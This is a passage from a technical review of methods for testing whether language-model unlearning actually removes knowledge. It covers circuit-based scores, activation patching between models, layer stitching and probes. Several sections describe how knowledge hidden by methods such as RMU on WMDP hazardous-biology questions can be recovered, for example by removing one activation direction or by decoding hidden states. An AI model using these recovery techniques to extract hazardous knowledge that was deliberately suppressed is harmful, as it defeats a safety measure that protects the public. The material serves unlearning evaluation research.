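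### Redirection can give a CAD of 0 or 1

Sadhu and colleagues argue that a method which doesn't change the circuit's own weights cannot produce a high CAD. The calculation below, which is not from any of the papers discussed here, tests this claim.

Suppose the circuit in the two-dimensional example has one connection, which carries the birthplace coordinate $s$, 1 for author X and −1 for author Y. The difference between the logits for Lisbon and Oslo is $6s$. The signals differ by 2 and the gradient is 6, which gives a score of 12. Now change the model in three ways:

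| Model | Difference between signals | Gradient | Score | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 | 6 | 12 | – |
| Circuit no longer assembles the birthplace | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Later layer blocks the birthplace and adds a refusal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant shift toward a refusal | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

In the blocked model, the circuit still computes Lisbon for author X and Oslo for author Y, but the later layer uses neither, so changing the circuit's signal doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and CAD is 1, as it is for the dismantled circuit. Integrated gradients don't help, because the gradient is zero at every point between the two prompts.

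The constant shift adds the same vector for both authors, so it cancels when the method subtracts one signal from the other. It also doesn't change how the difference between the city logits depends on $s$. CAD is therefore 0, even though the model now replies "I don't know". Shen and colleagues designed LUNAR's training target as a constant shift of this kind, so the example gives a reason to expect a low CAD for LUNAR if later layers respond to the shift as simply as they do in the example.

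In a real model, the rescaling described earlier would reduce the gap between the shifted activations from 2 to 0.63. The effect of swapping the signal would then fall by 68%, so CAD would be about 0.68 if it used exact effects instead of gradients.

The choice between logits and probabilities matters even more. Before the shift, the model gives Lisbon a probability of 0.950 and Oslo 0.002 for author X, a difference of 0.948. For author Y the difference is −0.948, so swapping the signal changes it by 1.896. After the shift, "I don't know" takes most of the probability, and the same swap changes the difference by only 0.095. With enough steps, EAP-IG's scores match these effects, and

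$$\text{CAD} = \frac{1.896 - 0.095}{1.896} \approx 0.95$$

So the same redirected model has a CAD of 0 if we calculate it from logits and 0.95 if we use probabilities. Hanna and colleagues use either measure, depending on the task. Sadhu and colleagues call theirs a logit difference but write it as a difference between probabilities, so it isn't clear which they used.

Blocking at the output is also possible in a trained network. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a small model that outputs which attributes an input has. It keeps the encoder fixed and trains only the decoder and its bias to stop outputting one attribute. Changing the bias can then restore detection. If a low bias switched an output unit off completely, the gradient back through that unit would be zero even though the encoder was intact.

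Reporting the two factors of the score separately would make the comparison more useful. In the example, dismantling removes only the difference between the signals, and blocking removes only the gradient. The measurement would have to be taken at a point where the original model has finished assembling the answer, because earlier signals may still differ when a later part of the circuit has failed.

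### Problems with the published measurements

A good test of CAD needs a model that no longer gives the forgotten answers but still has the circuit that produces them. LUNAR's model didn't meet this requirement because it still answered most of the biology questions correctly. Its accuracy was 0.621, which means that it kept about 72% of its knowledge, using the same correction for guessing as before, so we would expect its CAD to be low.

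LUNAR's result on MUSE's Harry Potter material is more informative. The Llama model's score fell by almost half, from 0.365 to 0.187, while CAD was only 0.045. But on Qwen-3-8B, the published score rose from 0.024 before unlearning to 0.162 after it, so there was no forgetting to explain with CAD. Sadhu and colleagues also predict that a model trained to refuse everything would have a CAD near 0, but they don't report measuring one.

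The activation shifts make LUNAR's low CAD more puzzling. On the biology questions, LUNAR shifted activations inside the circuit by 1.187, so on average they moved by more than their original length. MANSU, which edits the circuit directly, shifted them by only 0.412. A constant shift could preserve the scores if everything downstream were nearly linear, but a change this large would ordinarily alter the gradients too.

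Sadhu and colleagues attribute LUNAR's score to its edit of a matrix outside the circuit, but the location of the edits clearly doesn't determine the score. Their control on the lowest-ranked components also edited weights outside the circuit, and its CAD was 0.511. Gradient ascent restricted to layers 14 to 16, all part of their ten-MLP circuit, had a CAD of 0.321.

In the tables, CAD equals the activation shift inside the circuit to three decimal places in all 40 cases, covering five likelihood-suppression methods, two models and four question sets. Sadhu and colleagues say that the two measures follow each other when an edit affects the whole network. This might explain a correlation, but not why a ratio of summed connection scores would exactly equal an average of relative changes in activation. The explanation also doesn't fit the version of gradient ascent that edits only three layers.

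A simpler explanation is that the same quantity was entered in both columns. If that quantity is the activation shift, the table gives no CAD for these methods, so readers can't compare them with LUNAR and MANSU on that measure. Sadhu and colleagues treat a gap between the two measures as a sign of a localized edit, but that gap would mean little if its absence in the other methods came from a recording error.

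LUNAR's figures are regular in a different way. The shift inside the circuit is 3.8 times the shift outside it in all eight combinations of model and question set, and LUNAR's CAD is exactly 0.002 lower on Qwen than on Llama for each of the four sets. Separate measurements would normally vary more, and the paper doesn't discuss this regularity. The ratio also conflicts with the paper's interpretation, given in an appendix, that a high ratio is evidence of a localized edit to the circuit, because LUNAR's ratio of 3.8 on the biology questions exceeds MANSU's 3.0.

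### Do the scores measure recall of the fact?

Sadhu and colleagues describe their clean prompt as a multiple-choice question followed by the correct answer, and their corrupted prompt as the same question followed by a wrong answer. The model's activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so if this description is exact, the activation differences between the two runs are zero throughout the question. The scores would then reflect how the model processes an answer it has been given, and would leave out how it recalls the answer. Changing the subject of the question in the corrupted prompt would avoid this problem.

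Even with suitable prompts, the scores can vary considerably. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated exact patching effects for GPT-2 small and found that a connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average. With edge attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the average. They then resampled the data and used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. Pairs of circuits shared an average of 56% of their combined connections. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 80% to call a circuit stable.

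*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also examines this instability and proposes a variant of EAP-IG whose circuits are at least as consistent as the original's. Sadhu and colleagues report that the same five MLPs ranked highest whether they used 20 or 50 questions, and three or five steps, which supports their choice of components. But they also report that the sizes of the scores varied, which matters because CAD depends on them.

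Suppose each connection's score varies between questions by as much as its average. Scoring an unchanged model on two separate samples of 50 questions would then give a CAD of roughly 0.16 from random variation alone. Using the same questions before and after unlearning avoids much of this variation, but the result may not hold for other questions. Repeating the measurement on many resampled sets of questions would show how well it generalizes.

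The circuit may also not be specific to the forgotten knowledge. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and disabled each one. When the circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLPs found by EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. These circuits shared many MLPs. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

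MANSU's circuit consists of whole MLPs, so a high CAD could mean that unlearning changed computations the model uses for many questions. Measuring CAD on retain-set questions would help test this. If unlearning had dismantled only the targeted knowledge, CAD should be high on the forget set and low on the retain set. Sadhu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

A small EAP-IG circuit can also omit much of what a model needs for a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that patches connections and measures the effect. In four models, ACDC's circuits preserved 79 to 99% of the original accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of connections preserved only 2 to 15%. EAP-IG needed far more connections to do comparably well.

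### ReLearn's comparison of circuits

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits by eye. Its method fine-tunes a model on vague replacements for the answers to be forgotten. When the model is asked how fans can contact a fictional person, its answer refers to established communication channels but omits the email address. This is close to redirection, but the new output is an evasive answer instead of a refusal.

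Xu and colleagues used a tool that draws the connections whose importance to a prediction exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.06, the original model and the models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO had similar circuits, while the ReLearn model's circuit had fewer connections associated with the sensitive names and details. At 0.08, no connections remained for the original model or the ReLearn model, but gradient ascent and NPO had strengthened some connections associated with the wording of the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that those two methods over-forget particular question patterns, whereas ReLearn weakens the associations with the person.

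The circuits look similar at the lower threshold, which fits the suspicion that suppressing likelihood can leave recall largely in place. But the evidence is a set of diagrams with no summary measure, and how similar the circuits look depends on the threshold. The models also produced very different text. In Xu and colleagues' examples, gradient ascent and NPO often led to endless repetitions of "at", while ReLearn gave fluent replies that avoided personal details. Connections to a person's name may have weakened because the new reply doesn't use it, even if the model could still recall the address. Scoring the original answer in every model would make the comparison fairer.

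### Predicting which facts are hard to unlearn

Circuits can also help to predict how hard a fact will be to unlearn. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, first run unlearning to find examples that the model forgets easily and examples that resist. They then use EAP-IG on the original model to find a circuit for each of these two groups. For any other example, they calculate how similar its circuit is to the easy one, $s_E$, and to the hard one, $s_H$. Its difficulty is

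$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

An example with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.5 to the hard one scores 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest).

To test the measure, they chose easy and hard forget sets from TOFU and applied the same unlearning methods to both. They scored forgetting from 0 to 100, with higher scores for replies that overlapped less with the forgotten answers. Averaged over four methods, the score was 61.1 for the easy set, 57.8 for TOFU's usual forget set and 43.7 for the hard set. With NPO, the score fell from 54.0 on the usual set to 35.7 on the hard one. Easy examples relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, while hard ones relied more on longer paths that ended closer to the output.

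Differences this large could distort a comparison between unlearning methods, because a method tested on facts that are easier to forget might appear to work better for that reason alone. Researchers who compare redirection with dismantling should therefore use the same forget set, or at least sets of similar difficulty.

The measure predicts how far answers will change immediately after unlearning, but not whether the original answers will return, so an "easy" fact may only be easy to suppress. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a high score means the model retains strong internal signals of the fact after unlearning. But they calculate the score from the original model, so it would be the same whether unlearning later dismantled the fact's circuit or redirected its output.

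## Detection by moving activations between models

Researchers can also test whether an unlearned model still assembles an answer by having a different model finish its computation. They do this with activation patching, which can test connections inside one model and also works between two models with the same architecture. They give both models the same question and copy the hidden state (the residual-stream vector) from a chosen layer of one model into the same layer of the other, whose remaining layers then produce the output.

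Suppose the original model is asked where author X was born and answers "Lisbon" after receiving a hidden state from an unlearned model. That state may still encode the birthplace, but the original model knows it too, so its later layers may have supplied the answer. Copying in the opposite direction has a similar problem, because a state from the original model can carry the answer into an unlearned model that has lost it. Feng, Xu and colleagues make a related criticism in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, which is that some unlearning tests add substantial new information to the model.

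| State copied from | Inserted into | What a right answer would suggest | Who else could have supplied the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unlearned | The later layers can still read the answer out | The original |
| Original | Retrained without the fact | The original had formed the answer by that layer | Nobody |
| Unlearned | Original | The unlearned model had formed the answer by that layer | The original |
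| Unlearned | Retrained without the fact | The unlearned model had formed the answer by that layer | Nobody |

The pairing in the last row would be the cleanest test of unlearning, but none of the studies below used it.

### Restoring one part at a time

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, wanted to know which change inside an unlearned model had suppressed its answers. They wrote the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ as a product:

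$$M^{\ell} = m^{\ell}\, W_V^{\ell}$$

The rows of the down-projection matrix $W_V$ are called value vectors, and earlier research suggested that they store facts. The coefficients $m$ depend on the input and determine how much of each value vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. Unlearning could suppress an answer by changing the value vectors, the coefficients or the output of the attention layers.

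Hong and colleagues made Llama2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter. They used DPO and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. They then restored the original value vectors, coefficients or attention outputs, five neighbouring layers at a time, and calculated a Knowledge Recovery Score:

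$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{restored}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each loss is the average squared difference between a model's logits and the original model's over the next 30 tokens. A score of 1 means the restored model's output matches the original's, and 0 means restoration made no difference.

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention outputs together gave more than 0.9. Restoring attention outputs alone gave scores above 0.3, but mostly because it changed the coefficients in later layers. When Hong and colleagues held the coefficients fixed, restoring the attention outputs raised the score to only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo.

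They conclude that these methods leave the stored knowledge in place and change how the model retrieves it. The value-vector result does show that changes to those vectors didn't suppress the answers. The coefficient result is weaker evidence, because the original model computed those coefficients while answering the same question. They are also so close to the output that they may largely determine the reply, so an unlearned model that had lost the fact might still produce it when given those coefficients.

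### A receiver that never learned the fact

In ordinary patching, the receiving model usually stores the fact already. Kim and colleagues give the example of causal tracing, in which researchers add noise to the subject of "The Space Needle is located in" and restore hidden states until the model outputs "Seattle" again. Because the model stores the fact throughout, a restored state might only help the model retrieve it.

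Their own experiment avoids this problem. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors and another on all but ten of them. For each token of the answers about those ten, they copied a single vector, the hidden state at the last position, from the first model into the second. The second model, which is the retrained reference mentioned earlier, predicted 61% of these tokens on its own and all of them with the copied vector. It had not been trained on those facts, so the missing information must have come from that vector.

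Success at the very last layer would be unsurprising, because the state there nearly determines the next token. How early the copying works is more informative. Kim and colleagues define the boundary between formation and readout as

$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : \text{copying at layer } k \text{ gives the right token for every } k \ge \ell\}$$

If copying works at one layer but fails at a later one, they treat the early success as noise. The widely varying depths mentioned earlier come from the 39% of tokens that the second model could not predict without help.

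This boundary shows when the answer reaches the last position, which may be well after the model first retrieves it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched short sentences in OLMo-2-13B and found that patching worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones. The vector at author X's name could therefore encode Lisbon many layers before the boundary.

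Kim and colleagues' experiment answers the objection that the receiving model may already know the fact. But it copies states from the original model, so it shows how recall normally works, not what survives unlearning.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copy activations from the unlearned model into the original. They use a retrained reference model to estimate how much the original could have filled in by itself. The resulting Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) runs from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in the reference model.

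They score only the words that state the fact, such as "Lisbon" in "Author X was born in Lisbon", and give every model the words before them. In the first stage, they copy the retrained model's states into the original at the positions that predict those words, one layer at a time. If the words consist of $T$ tokens and $s_t$ is the log probability of token $t$, the average drop at layer $\ell$ is

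$$\Delta^{S1}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t^{\text{full}} - s_{t,\ell}^{S1}\right)$$

Here $s^{\text{full}}$ comes from the original model and $s^{S1}$ from the same model with the copied states. A large drop means the original model's state contained something useful that the retrained model's state lacked. The score excludes layers where the drop is 0.05 or less.

The second stage repeats the procedure with states from the unlearned model, which gives a drop $\Delta^{S2}_{\ell}$. The ratio of the two drops, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is

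$$\text{LER}_{\ell} = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta^{S2}_{\ell}}{\Delta^{S1}_{\ell}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The score for one fact is a weighted average of these ratios, in which layers with larger first-stage drops count for more:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \Delta^{S1}_{\ell}\,\text{LER}_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta^{S1}_{\ell}}$$

The model's score is the average over all facts. The first stage partly answers the objection that the receiver can already produce the fact on its own. If the original's later layers can produce "Lisbon" without help from the copied state, they should also produce it when given the retrained model's state. The first-stage drop at that layer will then be small, so the layer will have little weight.

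The table applies the formula to three layers, with invented drops.

| State copied from | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | UDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model (first stage) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Model with a dismantled circuit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Model with a late redirection | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Model with the answer weakened throughout | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

For the dismantled circuit, the ratios are 1, 0.9 and 1, because the last one is capped. The score is therefore

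$$\frac{0.5 \times 1 + 1.0 \times 0.9 + 1.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5} \approx 0.97$$

The last two models have the same score but very different drops across layers, so the layer-by-layer results are more informative than the score. After a late redirection, the drops should stay near zero through the layers that form the answer and then jump where the redirection acts. If the circuit was dismantled, the drops should match the retrained model's from the first layer at which the original model's state carries useful information.

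Redirection in a middle layer would be harder to recognize, as the two-dimensional example shows (this calculation is not from Lee and colleagues). Redirection moves author X's activation from (1, 0) to (1, 3), where the first coordinate encodes Lisbon and the second the tendency to decline. The original model's later layers can also produce refusals, so copying (1, 3) into that model makes it answer "I don't know" too, and the log probability of "Lisbon" falls by 3.0. Copying a retrained model's state for an unknown author, (0, 0), makes "Lisbon", "Oslo" and "I don't know" equally likely, and the log probability of "Lisbon" falls by only 1.05. The ratio of the first fall to the second is capped at 1, so the method would count the birthplace as erased although the copied state still encodes it.

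Comparing the logit of the right answer with that of a wrong one would avoid this error. With (1, 3), the logit for Lisbon is still 6 higher than the logit for Oslo, as it was before unlearning, while the two are equal with (0, 0).

### Depth scores for eight unlearning methods

Lee and colleagues checked the score on models trained without 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set. For Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.000, 0.101, 0.455 and 1.000. The last is 1 by construction, because that model supplied the first-stage states, but the others also rise roughly in proportion to the share left out. In a further test with 60 models, there was a 97% chance that a randomly chosen model trained without the forget set scored higher than one trained with it. A cutoff of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

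The table shows the scores of Llama-3.2-1B models after they unlearned 20 TOFU authors. For each method, Lee and colleagues chose the settings that did best on other measures of forgetting, privacy and general ability.

| Method | Training | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitate the original's predictions with the answer's logits lowered | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefer an invented alternative to the answer | 0.816 |
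| SimNPO | Lower the answer's probability | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer a refusal to the answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Push activations toward a random vector | 0.667 |
| NPO | Lower the answer's probability | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Fine-tune on refusals | 0.251 |

Fine-tuning on refusals has by far the lowest score, which fits the idea that redirection leaves recall working. But IdkDPO, which also trains the model to refuse, scores higher than NPO, perhaps because it penalizes the right answer as well. Scores also depend on the training settings. When Lee and colleagues included UDS in selecting those settings, they chose a higher learning rate for NPO, and its score rose by 0.199, which would put it above the 0.77 threshold.

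UDS can differ from simpler measurements such as the logit lens, which TULIP also uses. In one example from an IdkDPO model, where the forgotten answer was the genre "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, while UDS was only 0.209. Lee and colleagues suggest that unlearning had shifted the states so that the logit lens could no longer decode the answer from them, although the original model's remaining layers still could.

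In this example, a test of the unlearned model's ordinary output would also have found the answer if the test had supplied the answer's opening words. A state copied at the last layer gives almost the same output as the unlearned model, and the drop there was 0.436. So given those opening words, the unlearned model still assigned the tokens of "historical fiction" about 65% of their original probability on average, compared with 18% for the retrained model.

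In one model fine-tuned on refusals, the score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but between 0.025 and 0.049 for every other type, including names and book titles. Lee and colleagues argue that "I don't know" contradicts a yes or no, so training on it changes deeper layers. But the opening words may also explain the difference. A yes-or-no answer has none, so the score is measured at the first token of the reply, where "I don't know" competes directly with the answer. The copied state could then carry the refusal into the original model, as in the two-dimensional calculation, and the score would measure refusal instead of erasure.

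A high score can also come from damage. If unlearning adds a large random vector to a state, the original model's later layers may fail to extract the fact even if the state still encodes it. A model running with another model's states can also behave unlike either one. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved states between a base model, which scored 0.43 on the paper's measure, and its fine-tuned version, which scored −0.04. The base model's score fell to −0.48 when it was given some of the fine-tuned model's layer 12 states, a drop about twice the gap between the two models' original scores.

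The first stage needs a retrained model, which most developers don't have. Without one, researchers can still rank unlearned models by their average second-stage drop. Across 150 models, this gave nearly the same ranking as UDS (a rank correlation of 0.994), but the drops alone don't measure how close a model is to the retrained standard.

Lee and colleagues also propose that if a model scores well on UDS, developers might not need to repeat their tests after quantization or relearning, because UDS remained fairly stable under both. They checked this only on models that UDS had already classified as unlearned. All their tests used TOFU, whose facts models learn through fine-tuning, and none included LUNAR.

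### Exchanging layers between models

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. They used a method they call stitching, which copies the original model's states into each version at every token position. This is equivalent to running the original model's layers up to a chosen point and the unlearned model's layers after that. They also swapped single layers and groups of neighbouring layers.

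Besides RMU and SimNPO, the experiments covered ELM, which edits only layers 5 to 8. The original model answered 65.0% of the 1,273 questions correctly. The table gives the best reported accuracy for each number of restored layers.

| Original layers restored | RMU | ELM | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.303 | 0.242 | 0.460 |
| One | 0.63 | – | 0.55 |
| Two | – | 0.64 | – |
| Four | – | – | 0.62 |
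| Eight | – | – | 0.64 |

RMU edited layers 6, 7 and 8. Restoring layer 6 raised accuracy to 0.63 and restoring layer 7 raised it to 0.62, although two edited layers remained each time. Inserting any one of RMU's edited layers into the original model left accuracy at 0.64 to 0.66, while inserting all three lowered it to 0.30. This suggests that the three edited layers together produce a disturbance and that restoring one of them largely prevents it, since layers 6 and 7 are unlikely to each contain nearly everything the model knows about hazardous biology.

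SimNPO's changes are more spread out. Groups of eight original layers restored accuracy to between 0.62 and 0.64 wherever the group started between layers 6 and 11, but the best group of four did nearly as well. Inserting groups of up to eight SimNPO layers into the original never lowered its accuracy below 0.57.

The original model's states or weights may have supplied the knowledge, so these results don't prove that the unlearned models had kept it. To check, Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same questions with the four options in a different order, then copied its states into the unlearned models. The unlearned models usually chose the letter that was right for the reordered question. For RMU at layer 6, 60.6% of answers matched the reordered question and 12.6% matched the original one. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the answer came from the original model's states.

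The test doesn't quite show that, because copying the state at every position also replaces the unlearned model's input with the reordered question. Its later layers would therefore choose that question's letter even if they worked out the answer themselves. Layer 6 would also be early for a model to have settled on a letter, since Llama-3.1-8B did so only between layers 15 and 18. When Sharma and Trivedi copied only the state at the last position, accuracy barely changed for RMU and ELM, probably because the answer had not yet reached that position.

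### How much of RMU's effect is shallow

A better test uses only the unlearned model. Sharma and Trivedi took each unlearned model's average activation on the biology questions and subtracted its average on MMLU. They then removed the resulting direction from the model's activations at one layer and tested the model on 891 other biology questions. Accuracy rose from 0.310 to 0.489 for RMU and from 0.241 to 0.394 for ELM. MMLU scores rose slightly, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

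Using one fixed direction recovered about half of the lost accuracy for RMU and over a third for ELM. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so this is good evidence that some of the knowledge had survived. Sharma and Trivedi did not report the same test for SimNPO.

The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* had reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. It compared the same RMU model with the original on hazardous prompts and used the average difference in their activations to estimate the "junk" vector that RMU adds. Removing this direction recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. This method uses the original model only to find a fixed direction, so the original can't supply individual answers either. Sharma and Trivedi also used the average difference between the two models, adding twice that difference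 back to the RMU model's activations. This raised accuracy on the biology questions to 0.552, again recovering about 71% of the loss.

RMU's effect can therefore fairly be called "mostly shallow" in biology, but not in cybersecurity, where most of the loss remained. The post's hypothesis about the deeper part is that RMU may redirect the output of neurons that were useful for hazardous subjects, so that they write junk instead of their original contribution. Preliminary tests were inconclusive.

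The recovered accuracy may not all come from hazardous knowledge. Removing the disturbance also restores the model's ability to reason about a question, and a model that had never seen hazardous biology could use general biology to rule out some options. A reference model retrained without the hazardous material would show how many questions such a model gets right, but neither study had one.

None of the three unlearned models learned to refuse. The closest evidence on refusals comes from another experiment by Sharma and Trivedi, who copied states from base models into chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Copying states at later layers generally produced fewer refusals. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, copying at about 31% of the model's depth brought the refusal rate halfway down to the base model's, but Tülu-3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, required copying at about 88%. Noise of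 the same size as the copied change left refusals intact. If unlearning by refusal works the same way, redirection can start early in some models, and the late jump in the three-layer example won't always appear.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They took an existing vision transformer, pretrained on a large image collection, and fine-tuned it on ten-class datasets, including CIFAR-10. They then used each method to make the model forget one class (birds, for CIFAR-10).

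Like PISCES, their method uses a sparse autoencoder, from which they selected 20 features typical of birds. Removing these features from the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes. They then restored the features in each unlearned model. If a feature has the value $h_{\text{orig}}$ in the original model and $h_{\text{unl}}$ in the unlearned one, its new value is

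$$\hat h = h_{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{unl}})$$

The table gives accuracy on birds for four of the methods, in percent.

| Method | Before restoration | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained model | 0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Training with random labels | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bad-T, which imitates an incompetent teacher | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
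| EU-K, which resets some layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jang and colleagues define deletion as the removal of a class from every layer, and conclude that most of the methods only suppress it. By this definition, retraining doesn't delete the class either. They explain that the pretrained model had already learned features useful for recognizing birds, and fine-tuning without birds did not remove them. If the developer only has to remove the influence of the fine-tuning images, those features can remain, and a high restoration rate is evidence of failure only if it exceeds the retrained model's.

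The strength of the intervention makes the results harder to interpret. Jang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so a feature that is 1 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one becomes 10. Adding ten times the missing signal, taken from a model that could recognize birds, might produce the answer "bird" whatever the picture showed. Applying the same change to pictures of other animals would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a control.

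A score of zero is also ambiguous. Jang and colleagues take EU-K's result as a sign of deletion, but if the layers it reset are the ones that read bird features, those features could remain in earlier layers. Jang and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights, and that their results may not apply to other kinds of model.

### A test that no study has run

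Copying states from an unlearned language model into a reference model retrained without the fact would rule out both the reference model's own knowledge and the original model as sources of the answer. Kim and colleagues have shown that such a reference model can produce an answer from a single copied state.

In the two-dimensional example, a redirected model would pass on (1, 3). The reference would refuse, but its logit for Lisbon would be 6 higher than for Oslo. A model whose circuit had been dismantled would pass on (0, 3), and the two cities would have equal logits. Because the reference would refuse in both cases, the researchers would have to compare the logits of right and wrong answers across many facts.

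A positive result would be strong evidence that the unlearned model still forms the answer. A negative result would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a shift as large as LUNAR's could prevent the reference model from decoding a fact that the activations still contain.

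## Detection by decoding hidden states

In a patching experiment, the original model finishes the unlearned model's computation. A probe uses a small decoder instead. Researchers run the unlearned model on forget-set questions, record its hidden states at one layer, and train the decoder to predict the answers from those states, keeping the unlearned model's weights frozen. Unlike the original model, a new decoder has learned only what its training examples contained.

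Redirection to a refusal should be easy to detect by decoding hidden states. In the two-dimensional example, a probe on the birthplace coordinate can still distinguish Lisbon from Oslo, even though the model answers "I don't know" about both authors.

### Training on some answers and testing on others

A hidden state in a 7-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 coordinates. With so many coordinates and only a few hundred examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so a high score on the questions it was trained on means little. Researchers therefore train the probe on one part of the forget set and test it on the rest.

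For multiple-choice questions, a linear classifier computes one score per option from the hidden state $h$:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) used such a probe to check whether an unlearned model still held hazardous knowledge that it no longer revealed. At every layer, the researchers trained the probe on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was only slightly better than random, so they concluded that unlearning had done more than hide the information. The unlearning method was CUT, an early version of RMU that shifted activations toward those of a model told it was a novice in the subject, whereas RMU pushes them toward a random vector.

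A generating probe produces text instead of choosing a letter. It scores every token in the vocabulary, adds the chosen token to the text, lets the frozen model compute the next hidden state, and repeats. Each step can still be linear, but the probe is far larger. For Llama2-7B, a four-way classifier has about 16,000 weights, while a matrix that scores all 32,000 tokens has 131 million.

### What the generating probes recovered

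In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, who also introduced leak@k, trained a generating probe at each layer. Each probe began as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, $W$. They trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Big[\sum_t \log P_{W^{(\ell)}}\big(a_t \mid R^{(\ell)}(q, a_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $R^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ after the question $q$ and the answer so far. They then scored the probe's replies to the remaining 20%.

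| Test | Model | Unlearning methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | For almost all methods, probes recovered more than the output revealed |
| MUSE news, verbatim text | Llama2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Probes recovered text at several layers |
| MUSE news, questions | Llama2-7B | The same five | Probes in the final layers beat the output for every method |
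| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Probes recovered substantial content, and RMU leaked more than NPO or SimNPO |

SAM here is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. The TOFU score measured whether a reply implied the right answer, the MUSE score measured how much its words overlapped with the right answer, and the WMDP score measured how much hazardous content another language model detected in it.

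One question was in what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party for John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The table compares the models' replies with the outputs of probes at layer 28, three layers before the last.

| Method | Probe at layer 28 | Model's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2005 | 2004 |
| SAM | 2005, then repeated fragments | 2001, with a remark that the article gives 2002 |
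| SimNPO | 2005, then the couple's names | 2000 |

The answer "2005" is striking because the probes had not trained on this question, but a model that had never seen the article might encode the same year. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which Llama2-7B may well have learned in pretraining.

The wider results also need some caution, because many of these models still output much of the information they were meant to unlearn. On TOFU, 26.7% of the original model's replies implied the right answer, and 15.6% to 18.6% still did after unlearning with the three methods in the table. On questions about the news articles, the score fell from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4. Hidden states must contain the answers that a model still gives. The verbatim test is more informative for NPO, SURE and SAM, because their output scores had fallen from 56.3 to 0.3 or less. Reisizadeh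 and colleagues describe verbatim leakage as near zero for all five methods, but their table lists 22.5 for GradDiff and 13.9 for SimNPO.

### Why RMU can look clean to a linear probe

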